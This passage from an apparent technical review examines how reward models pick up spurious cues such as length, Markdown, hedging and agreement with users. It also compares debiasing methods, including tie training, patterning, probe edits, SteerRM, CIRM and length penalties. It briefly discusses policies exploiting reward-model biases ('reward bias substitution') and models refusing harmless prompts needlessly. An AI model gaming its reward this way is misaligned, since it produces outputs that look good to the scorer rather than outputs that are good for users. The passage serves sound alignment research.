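With ρ = 0.6, m = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the weights are about 0.41 for quality and 0.16 for length. If b is zero, chosen responses are still longer by 0.3 on average and length is still correlated with quality, but the two channels cancel exactly, so the weight on length is zero.

This cancellation occurs if the labels depend only on quality, the learner observes quality exactly, and the differences between responses are jointly Gaussian before labeling. The average difference in length is then ρ times the difference in quality, so b must be zero. Moya and colleagues explain in the appendix that "generically" excludes a measure-zero set of cases, which amounts to ruling out exact cancellation. That would be reasonable if μ and Σ were arbitrary, but they also assume that changing a spurious feature leaves preferences unchanged, which makes the excluded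 case a natural one.

The same conclusion holds for the full logistic loss without the Gaussian assumption. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on features available to the learner, the correct weights minimise the loss, and the correct weight on length is zero.

The appendices show that the experiments avoid this case in several ways. In the main description of the linear experiments, the labels depend on all the features, so the simulated annotators can reward spurious ones directly. In a small reward-model experiment, one causal feature and the spurious feature always change together in the training comparisons, so the data cannot separate their effects.

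One variant does use labels that depend only on visible causal features. Its spurious weights overshot the formula's prediction early in training, then drifted down but ended above it. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to scores that had become too large for the approximation. The downward drift would also fit a final weight close to zero. Another linear experiment is described as using the same kind of labels, yet its accuracy fell to just below chance when the spurious features changed sign. Correlation with visible quality should not cause such a large drop, so the spurious features probably carried extra information about the labels.

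In the neural-network experiment, the labels depend on a hidden quality that the learner sees only through noisy features. This noise is enough to bring the spurious weight back. If the learner in the example with b = 0 has a measure of quality that correlates only 0.8 with true quality, the average difference in measured quality falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the correlation between measured quality and length falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Chosen responses are still 0.3 longer. The weight on length is now 0.14, although the labels still depend only on quality.

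The reward model that cannot detect whether an answer mentions the century rule is in the same position. No real reward model measures quality exactly, so the theorem's conclusion probably holds in practice. But in that case, the weight on the spurious feature is partly a sensible use of evidence.

### Why more data does not help

The weights depend only on averages over the training distribution. More pairs of the same kind make the estimates of those averages more precise but don't change the averages themselves, so in the example with b = 0.1, the weight on length converges to 0.16, not zero.

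Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance at deployment into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the change in the data and does not shrink as the training set grows. In the example, the average margin, β v · Δ, is 0.53 in training, where the better responses are 0.4 longer on average. If the better responses become 0.4 shorter and nothing else changes, the margin falls to 0.28. Relying on length does no harm if the relationship between length and quality stays the same.

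A spurious weight does not always reduce a policy's accuracy much, either. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained three Llama models on nine datasets with planted cues. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the chosen responses, and with KTO, which learns from responses labeled good or bad. The cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at each level for five of the datasets.

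| Task and planted cue | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: correct answers contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Math: correct answers are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
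| Questions about a document: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

DPO's accuracy changed by at most three percentage points on any of the nine datasets. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference-based methods are relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT does better at answering questions about documents. But DPO may have been robust partly because it changed the models so little. It made one pass over the data, while SFT made three at a learning rate nearly seven times as high. The DPO models scored between 77.5% and 78.7% on all the math datasets, whatever the cue. Testing the models before this training would show how much each method had changed them.

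Accuracy can also miss exploitation. A policy that adds an unnecessary date to every correct answer may still get full marks.

### Why random labels reduce reliance

Suppose a reward model scores one of two equally good responses a point higher because it is longer, and a coin toss decides which one is labeled as chosen. If the longer response is chosen, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. If the shorter one is chosen, the loss pushes them together with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. On average, training therefore shrinks the gap until the scores are equal. The same happens for any other feature that differs between the two responses, so the developer does not need a list of spurious features.

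In the formula for the weights, ties leave the direction of μ unchanged but increase the entries of Σ for spurious features. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ₀ the average squared difference in the spurious feature among those pairs, and s² the same quantity among the ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and equally variable, tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

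αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)s²)

The proof also requires that the ties do not strengthen the overall pull towards spurious features. The next table shows the weights after tie training in the two-feature example, with λ₀ = 1 and s² = 5. They are again in units of 2/β and do not come from the paper.

| Share of ties | Upper limit on the factor | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
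| 10% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The weight on quality rises towards 0.5, the value the model would learn if quality were its only input. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten features, where ties brought the learned causal weights up to about 80% closer to those learned without spurious features. Ties between responses of slightly different quality still worked, as long as the quality differences were small compared with the spurious ones.

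Tie training is efficient only when the tied responses differ greatly in their spurious features. If they differ in length no more than ordinary pairs do, s² equals λ₀, and making 10% of the data ties guarantees only a 10% reduction. Training only on ties would drive the spurious weights to zero, but the model would not learn which responses are better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs in which the rejected response always contains the added feature. These pairs can remove a bias with fewer examples than tie training, but they continue to lower the feature's weight after it reaches zero, so the model can end up penalizing the feature.

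### The neural-network and hotel tests

Moya and colleagues tested whether the effect holds outside a linear model by training a small neural network on causal and spurious features mixed by a fixed random network. They then evaluated it on pairs in which the relationship between the spurious features and quality was reversed. Accuracy on these pairs levelled off at about 25%, even as the number of ordinary training pairs increased to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70%, and accuracy on data like the training set did not fall. With few training pairs, ties made little visible difference.

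The shortcut in this test was extreme. The listed settings suggest that one spurious feature equaled six times the hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, while the noise in each causal feature had a standard deviation of 1.0. The spurious feature therefore predicted quality much better than all the causal features combined.

In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between two hotels. A formula computed each hotel's value from its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but correlated almost perfectly with it in training. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the combined data.

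In the "informative" ties, two hotels had nearly the same value, but one had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive. In the "non-informative" ties, the spurious details varied with the small difference in value. The "suppressed" test removed the correlation between these details and value, and the "reversed" test made the better hotel look worse.

| Training data | Same as training | Suppressed | Reversed |
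|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64% to 87% and left it at 92% on pairs like those in training. Both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference between them on the reversed test comes from the spurious contrast. In separate runs, using ties for 10% of the data produced about half of the total improvement.

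The tie-trained model unexpectedly did better on the reversed test than on the suppressed one, probably because it still relied to some extent on the misleading details. In the reversed test, these details are almost a fixed function of value, so a moderate weight on them weakens the signal from value but does not usually change the order of the hotels. In the suppressed test, the same weight adds random noise. The nine-point gain on the suppressed test may therefore be a better guide to the remaining problem.

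Tie training also did not remove every bias. On the reversed test, the tie-trained model was right 92.9% of the time when Hotel B was better but 80.6% of the time when Hotel A was better.

### Selective Tie Learning

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose ties. The average push from a tie with score gap z is proportional to tanh(z/2), so a gap of 2 produces about 15 times the push of a gap of 0.1. The method first trains a model on ordinary pairs, then scores the available ties and keeps those with the largest gaps. A version that needs more compute also estimates whether each tie pushes the weights in a useful direction, because some ties increase reliance on spurious features.

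In a linear model, the more compute-intensive estimate correctly predicted whether a single tie would increase or reduce reliance in 99.8% of cases. But the less compute-intensive method chose ties about as well. With 100 selected ties, it reached the same accuracy on reversed data as random selection did with about 300.

Selecting ties with large gaps also helped language models. On a new version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Another task used pairs from the safety-labeled dataset PKU-SafeRLHF in which the safe response was always the chosen one. The team inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more of them into the safe one. Each tie compared a safe response with the same text without emojis. When the pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

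A model could score high on reversed data because it has learned the opposite shortcut, and RM-Bench's Hard score has the same weakness. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore also tested models on data where the spurious features carry no information. On this data, the linear model's accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ties. This suggests that the selected ties removed the shortcut rather than reversing it.

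Tie training slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training set. The linear model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% when it trained on all 500 available ties, and the neural network's fell by about one point. This loss is expected when a spurious feature carries real information about hidden quality. In these two experiments, the spurious features were as informative about quality as the causal ones.

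Choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps could be risky with real annotations. If a reward model gives two supposedly equal responses very different scores, it may be relying on length, or one response may be better. The method would favor both kinds of pair, and random labels on the second kind would weaken what the model has learned about quality. JTT has a similar problem with wrong labels. The experiments avoid mislabeled ties because a program builds each tie by changing only spurious features.

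### Deciding that two responses are equal

In an online discussion of the original paper, one reader objected that weakening a spurious correlation by changing the dataset seemed "somewhat like cheating". The authors replied that tie training does change the data, but that the change is especially easy to make because nobody has to decide which response is better or name the feature to remove. They also argued that labeling the slightly better response in each tie wouldn't help much, because length or polish is most likely to sway a judge when the decision is close.

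That reply still depends on someone recognizing a tie. The same reader asked how the method would separate good answers from answers that only look good to a fallible judge. The authors answered that tie training addresses what a model learns from correct preferences and does not fix preferences that reward the wrong thing. Another reader suggested using careful judgments to find ties that would mislead a hasty judge. The authors agreed that this could reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but said the model would still be limited by the careful judgments. The reader wanted to see a real test before drawing conclusions.

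If annotators are biased, the ties they choose would be biased too. Suppose they treat one unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. The pairs they call equal will tend to match a longer response with a slightly better one. To score those pairs equally, a reward model must give length 0.2 times the weight it gives quality, so training on more ties would push this ratio towards 0.2 instead of zero. In the two-feature example, the ratio was 0.38 before tie training, so even these ties would reduce the length bias, but they wouldn't remove it.

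The main tests cannot show how serious this problem is, because they use synthetic preferences or planted cues. A program generates the hotels, so their exact value is known, and removing an emoji hardly changes an answer. Shortening an explanation without losing anything useful is harder. Moya and colleagues suggest changing features such as length or formatting while preserving content, or building ties from responses to other prompts when the spurious features are unknown. Like the off-topic responses in RRM, ties built from responses to other prompts may not stop a reward model from scoring relevant answers by length.

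## Reweighting the data or editing the trained reward model

Tie training adds new pairs to the dataset, whereas *Patterning in Practice* reweights the existing pairs. Its method, patterning, needs only a benchmark that reveals the bias, not a list of spurious features. Three other methods instead edit a trained reward model by suppressing part of its internal representation of a response.

### How patterning sets the weights

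The patterning team first trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct as a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Retraining it once for each pair, with that pair left out, would show how the pair affects the model, but would take far too much compute. Instead, they kept training the finished model with random noise at every step and a pull back toward its starting point. This gave 400 slightly different versions that still fit the training data. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and the average loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits.

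Suppose the versions with an unusually low loss on one pair tend to have a high loss on Hard. Giving that pair more weight should then raise the Hard loss. The size of this effect is the pair's susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The next step is to choose a target. The main experiment used +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, so it asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on the other two. Patterning then finds the smallest weight changes that would produce this target if the losses responded linearly:

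weight of pair j = 1 + α · χⱼᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹t

Here t is the target, χ is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each split and a column for each pair, χⱼ is the column for pair j, and α sets the strength. The team then trains a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

A made-up example with three pairs and two splits shows what the formula does. The target is +1 for Easy and −1 for Hard.

| Pair | Effect of extra weight on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 3 |
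|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer response won | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B: shorter response won | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C: equal lengths | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the higher strength, pair A gets a negative weight. When a weight is negative, the team swaps the chosen and rejected responses and uses the weight's absolute value. In the main experiment, this reversed the labels of almost 4,000 pairs (5.3%).

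Pair C would improve the model on both splits, but its weight does not change because the target is for Easy to get worse. For a similar reason, patterning reduced the influence of 22,624 real pairs from a source called Magpie Ultra. Extra weight on them would lower the loss on most splits, but it would help Easy more than Hard.

### Whether patterning removes the bias or offsets it

The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs. The milder target emphasizes Easy more but uses a lower α. The fifteen-part version sets separate Easy, Normal and Hard targets for five domains, counting safety prompts that should be refused separately from those that should be answered.

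| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three-part target, milder | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, Hard rose by 14.2 points and Easy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, and RewardBench 2 by 1.4. Some fall on Easy is expected from any successful debiasing, since style helps on that split. If style no longer mattered at all, Easy and Hard would both end up close to Normal. The results by domain show how far that happened:

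| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In Chat, Easy and Hard are both at about 66%, but Normal is at 74%. A reward model could produce this pattern by favoring style on some prompts and penalizing it on others, so that the two preferences cancel on average. Part of the gap with Normal may also come from the short versions, which leave out content. In Code, the results did not change. On safety prompts that should be answered, the model now does much better when the correct answer is the plainer one, so the bias has reversed. The smaller overall gap between Easy and Hard is an average of these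 different outcomes.

The evaluation also favors patterning, because the same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts define the target and measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a separate test, but the team consulted it when choosing the target and α. A simple improvement would be to set the target with half of the RM-Bench prompts and test on the other half. Testing on RMGAP would be even more informative, because a fixed preference for or against a style doesn't raise the score there.

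Length explains only part of what patterning does. The weights correlate at −0.23 with how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one. Among pairs of similar length, the weights are almost unrelated to lists or headers, so patterning does not seem to target formatting separately.

The team also tried weights based on length alone. In a single run, Hard rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. The comparison is unfair because these weights were much more extreme. A length difference one standard deviation above average lowered a pair's weight by about 2.5, whereas the patterning weights have a standard deviation of 0.56. The team acknowledges that another strength might give a better trade-off, so a gentler length correction, which needs much less computation, could still match patterning.

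### Tracing the safety side effect

Because each weight belongs to one pair, the team could look for the cause of the collapse on answerable safety prompts. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was a real answer more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had their labels reversed. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and involved harmless prompts that sound alarming. Patterning had treated these pairs as examples of length bias, although they teach the model not to refuse needlessly.

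To test this explanation, the team set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on the answerable safety prompts rose from 52.2% to 83.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The overall Hard score stayed at about 57%, and the RewardBench 2 score did not change. Reweighting fewer than 3% of the pairs had therefore caused most of the loss without improving the Hard score.

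The fifteen-part target avoids the collapse without this repair. In Chat, it raises Hard by 12 points and Normal by 4.5 while lowering Easy by 2, which looks more like better judgment than a trade-off between the splits. But it reverses the labels of 18% of the training pairs and lowers the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. A more detailed target also makes it easier for the weights to fit RM-Bench specifically.

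### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 chips, and each new target needs another full training run. Reusing the weights on other models would avoid repeating the estimation. The weights from Gemma 2 9B raised Hard by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but lowered Easy by 17.7 and 16.0 points, respectively.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the same weights raised Hard by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6). The fifteen-part weights did worse, raising Hard by 1.9 points and lowering RewardBench 2 by 4.8. If the weights captured only which pairs are misleading, they should have helped Llama about as much as Gemma. They evidently also depend on how each model family learns from those pairs, although training settings such as the learning rate differed too.

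### Length bias in both directions

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues measured biases in five trained reward models and tried to remove them without retraining. Four of the models are recent, and the fifth is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

The length test used grade-school math questions. For each one, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, then padded the correct one, to an average of 477 words. A model that does not rely on length should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. The table gives the share of questions on which the reward model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the edit.

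| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

Before the edit, the DeBERTa model strongly favored padding, while the four newer models penalized it. Fein and colleagues suggest that curating the training data to counter length bias went too far. However, they describe checking the solutions only before padding, so some padded solutions may contain new errors.

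The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts, so a single number for a model's length bias can be misleading. When the same Skywork models scored 64 responses to each of several hundred general requests, longer responses tended to get slightly higher scores, with average correlations of 0.07 to 0.13.

### Removing a direction with a probe

The edit uses a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal representation that separates examples with a feature from examples without it. For length, Fein and colleagues average the final representations of the padded solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they change every representation h to

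h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the last layer is linear with weights w, this has the same effect as keeping h and replacing w with w − (w · p)p. The edit is conceptually similar to LEACE and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Removing a probe's direction from the reward model's weights works well only if the probe isolates the feature. Suppose a representation has one number for quality and one for length, with weights of 1 and 0.3. If the probe points only along length, the edit leaves weights of 1 and 0, as intended. If the probe also picks up quality, as with p = (0.6, 0.8), the edit leaves weights of about 0.50 and −0.37, so the model loses about half its sensitivity to quality and starts to penalize length.

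On the math questions, the edit closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models without lowering accuracy on concise solutions by more than half a point. For the DeBERTa model, it removed the preference for padding but left accuracy slightly below chance, because the model could not judge the mathematics even before the edit.

The preference for confident wording was a larger problem. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered its win rate against an unhedged incorrect answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A probe built from hedged and direct versions of the same answers nearly eliminated this penalty.

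The edited models also became more selective about hedging. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% on questions it got wrong. By the paper's standard, a model should always prefer the direct version when it can answer the question, so the fall to 65% made the model worse on those questions.

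In a related test, the responses ended with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. The test measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model, because stated confidence had already carried useful information there. Developers would need to test the strength of the edit on each model.

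Results for answer order were mixed. When a question listed its options in a sentence, the newer models tended to do better if the correct option came first. On math questions, this gap was 24 points for the Llama-based Skywork model, and the edit reduced it only to 19.

The edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. With the length probe, average RewardBench 2 scores fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues call all the edits "non-inferior", but their test allows a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard.

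They also used the length probe in best-of-N with 64 solutions to each math question. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Why flattery and model style resist

Sycophancy proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the response that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time.

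Editing the models with a probe for agreement made them accept fewer wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also made them reject correct ones. On one collection of reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3 accepted wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after it. On questions the model had originally got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

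The probe separates agreement from disagreement regardless of whether the user is right, so it can only weaken agreement in general. A linear probe that isolates agreement with mistaken users may not exist. When the team trained classifiers to distinguish it from agreement with correct users, they scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The evidence on model style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The study did not hold response quality fixed, so these correlations could partly reflect better answers and do not establish that the reward models rely on style.

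They class model style, like sycophancy, as too complex for a linear edit. Yet in all five models, removing a single direction reduced a style classifier's performance from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. The results were similar for length, which they class as simple. Showing that style resists a linear edit would require measuring how removing the direction changes the reward scores.

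### SteerRM

A probe compresses a feature into one direction, which may carry other information as well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, try to separate the two with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a model's internal state h into a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list. Training minimizes

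‖h − reconstruction(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features inactive. The main experiment uses autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They have 131,072 features per layer, of which about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the early layers.

To find formatting features, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and a plain version of each with the same words. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, selected the top ten, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Most of the strongest candidates were in the first few layers. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

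Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Replacing the internal state with its reconstruction changes the scores somewhat by itself, so part of the effect may not come from the ten features.

Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit failed. It subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's internal state for every response. On one Skywork model, this raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but cut Easy from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal from 74.9% to 54.0%. The edit was likely to do damage because it shifts plain responses as much as formatted ones. Fein and colleagues' probes remove only as much of a direction as each response contains and leave accuracy mostly intact, which suggests that a careful linear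 edit can work without sparse features.

Reusing the features on another model is risky. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork model's features to a Tulu reward model, its Hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal fell by more than ten points. Using 100 example pairs instead of 500 reduced the Skywork model's own gain on Hard from 9.2 points to 1.4.

SteerRM can target other cues, such as politeness. In 200 math and code comparisons, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answer lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. This gain is encouraging, but it amounts to only ten comparisons.

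### CIRM

Another approach is to intervene on individual neurons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) proposes CIRM, which identifies neurons whose activity correlates with one of five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. During scoring, CIRM fixes these neurons at their median values, so their activity no longer differs between two responses.

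Shinoda and colleagues tested CIRM on two older reward models, the 2-billion-parameter GRM and the larger FsfairX. It changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. On RM-Bench, accuracy on Hard rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX, while accuracy on Easy changed by half a point or less. The edit hardly affected length bias, though they present the result as debiasing without a trade-off. On RewardBench pairs where the rejected response was longer, CIRM improved accuracy by only 0.1 points for each model.

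Subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character had a much larger effect. For FsfairX, this length penalty raised accuracy on the same conflicting pairs from 77.9% to 85.1% and lowered it on the aligned pairs from 95.1% to 93.5%.

They also used the reward models to label data for DPO. In all four combinations of reward model and policy, CIRM's labels raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The length penalty raised this rate more each time but lowered the unadjusted win rate and made responses much shorter. For FsfairX, the longer response won 63% of the labeled pairs with or without CIRM, so less reliance on length probably doesn't explain the better policies.

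### Comparing the methods

The rows below come from different reward models, so small differences between rows mean little. Where the table gives two figures for one result, the first is for GRM and the second for FsfairX.

| Method | Needed in advance | What changes | Gain on conflicting pairs (points) | Cost elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three-part target | A benchmark that reveals the bias | The whole model, retrained on weighted pairs | Hard +14.2 | Easy −14.0, RewardBench 2 −1.4 |
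| Patterning, fifteen-part target | The same, divided by domain | The whole model, retrained on weighted pairs | Hard +10.2 | Easy −5.6, RewardBench 2 −4.3 |
| Linear probe for length | Examples with and without padding | One direction in the final representation | Padded correct answers +2.1 to +19.3 in newer models | RewardBench 2 −0.8 on average |
| SteerRM | Paired examples and a pretrained sparse autoencoder | Ten features in early layers | Hard +3.4 to +10.3 | Easy −3.6 to −6.7 |
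| CIRM | A way to count each cue, and 500 benchmark examples | Up to 1.7% of neurons | Hard +1.9, −0.8 | Easy −0.5, +0.5 |
| Length penalty | That the cue is length | The score only | Hard +5.6, +9.7 | Easy −2.7, −6.0 |

The length penalty does surprisingly well. Its gains on Hard are about as large as SteerRM's, its losses on Easy are similar, and Normal accuracy rose slightly for both reward models. Any more elaborate method for reducing length bias ought to beat it on the same reward model.

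A more flexible length correction can do worse than this fixed penalty. One such method estimates how scores vary with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. For FsfairX, it raised Hard to 80.1% but cut Easy to 59.6%, reversing the bias. Fein and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

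However, a length penalty can't help with overconfidence or flattery. Linear probes are an option for overconfidence that takes little compute, but flattery may require retraining, because the reward model has to learn to distinguish users who are right from users who are mistaken. One could try patterning, with a target that lowers the loss on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and holds it steady where the suggestion is correct. This target would penalize the indiscriminate disagreement that the linear probe produced.

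## When removing one bias strengthens another

A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's Hard score on RM-Bench by almost ten points, but the benchmark only compares existing responses. A policy trained on the penalized scores generates new responses and may find other ways to score well. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when a repair makes the reward model rely less on one spurious feature and the policy then exploits another.

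### A length penalty during training

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws several responses to each prompt (here four) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does very well on RM-Bench. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, setting λ to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each value.

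| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

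MMLU is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA requires free-form answers. The policy also gave its confidence that each TriviaQA answer was correct. Calibration error is the average gap between that confidence and accuracy. The next row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

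With a penalty of λ = 8, responses were 17% shorter than without one, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower, and confidence was four points higher. All three differences are statistically significant. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the lower accuracy and higher confidence.

However, confidence rose only slightly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the policy answering fewer trivia questions correctly. The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between runs. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, which is far too wide to come from sampling 1,000 questions.

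The penalty was also crude because Lamparth and colleagues did not base it on an estimate of how much the reward model relied on length. At λ = 8, responses became shorter than they were before training, so the penalty probably created a preference for brevity instead of just cancelling the one for length. At λ = 4, length stayed close to its starting level, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

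A length penalty can also reduce accuracy without a second bias. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), adding one to reinforcement learning shortened a model's reasoning and lowered its score on CL-bench from 24.6% to 20.9%. *Think Twice* (2026) shows how a length reward can discourage correct answers even when wrong ones earn nothing. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, and the three shorter correct answers earn 1 point each while the three longer ones earn 0.5. The average across all eight is 0.56, so training makes the longer correct answers less likely. Lack of room to reason is a less obvious explanation for the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, where answers need only a few words, but the experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss.

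### Why confidence can rise

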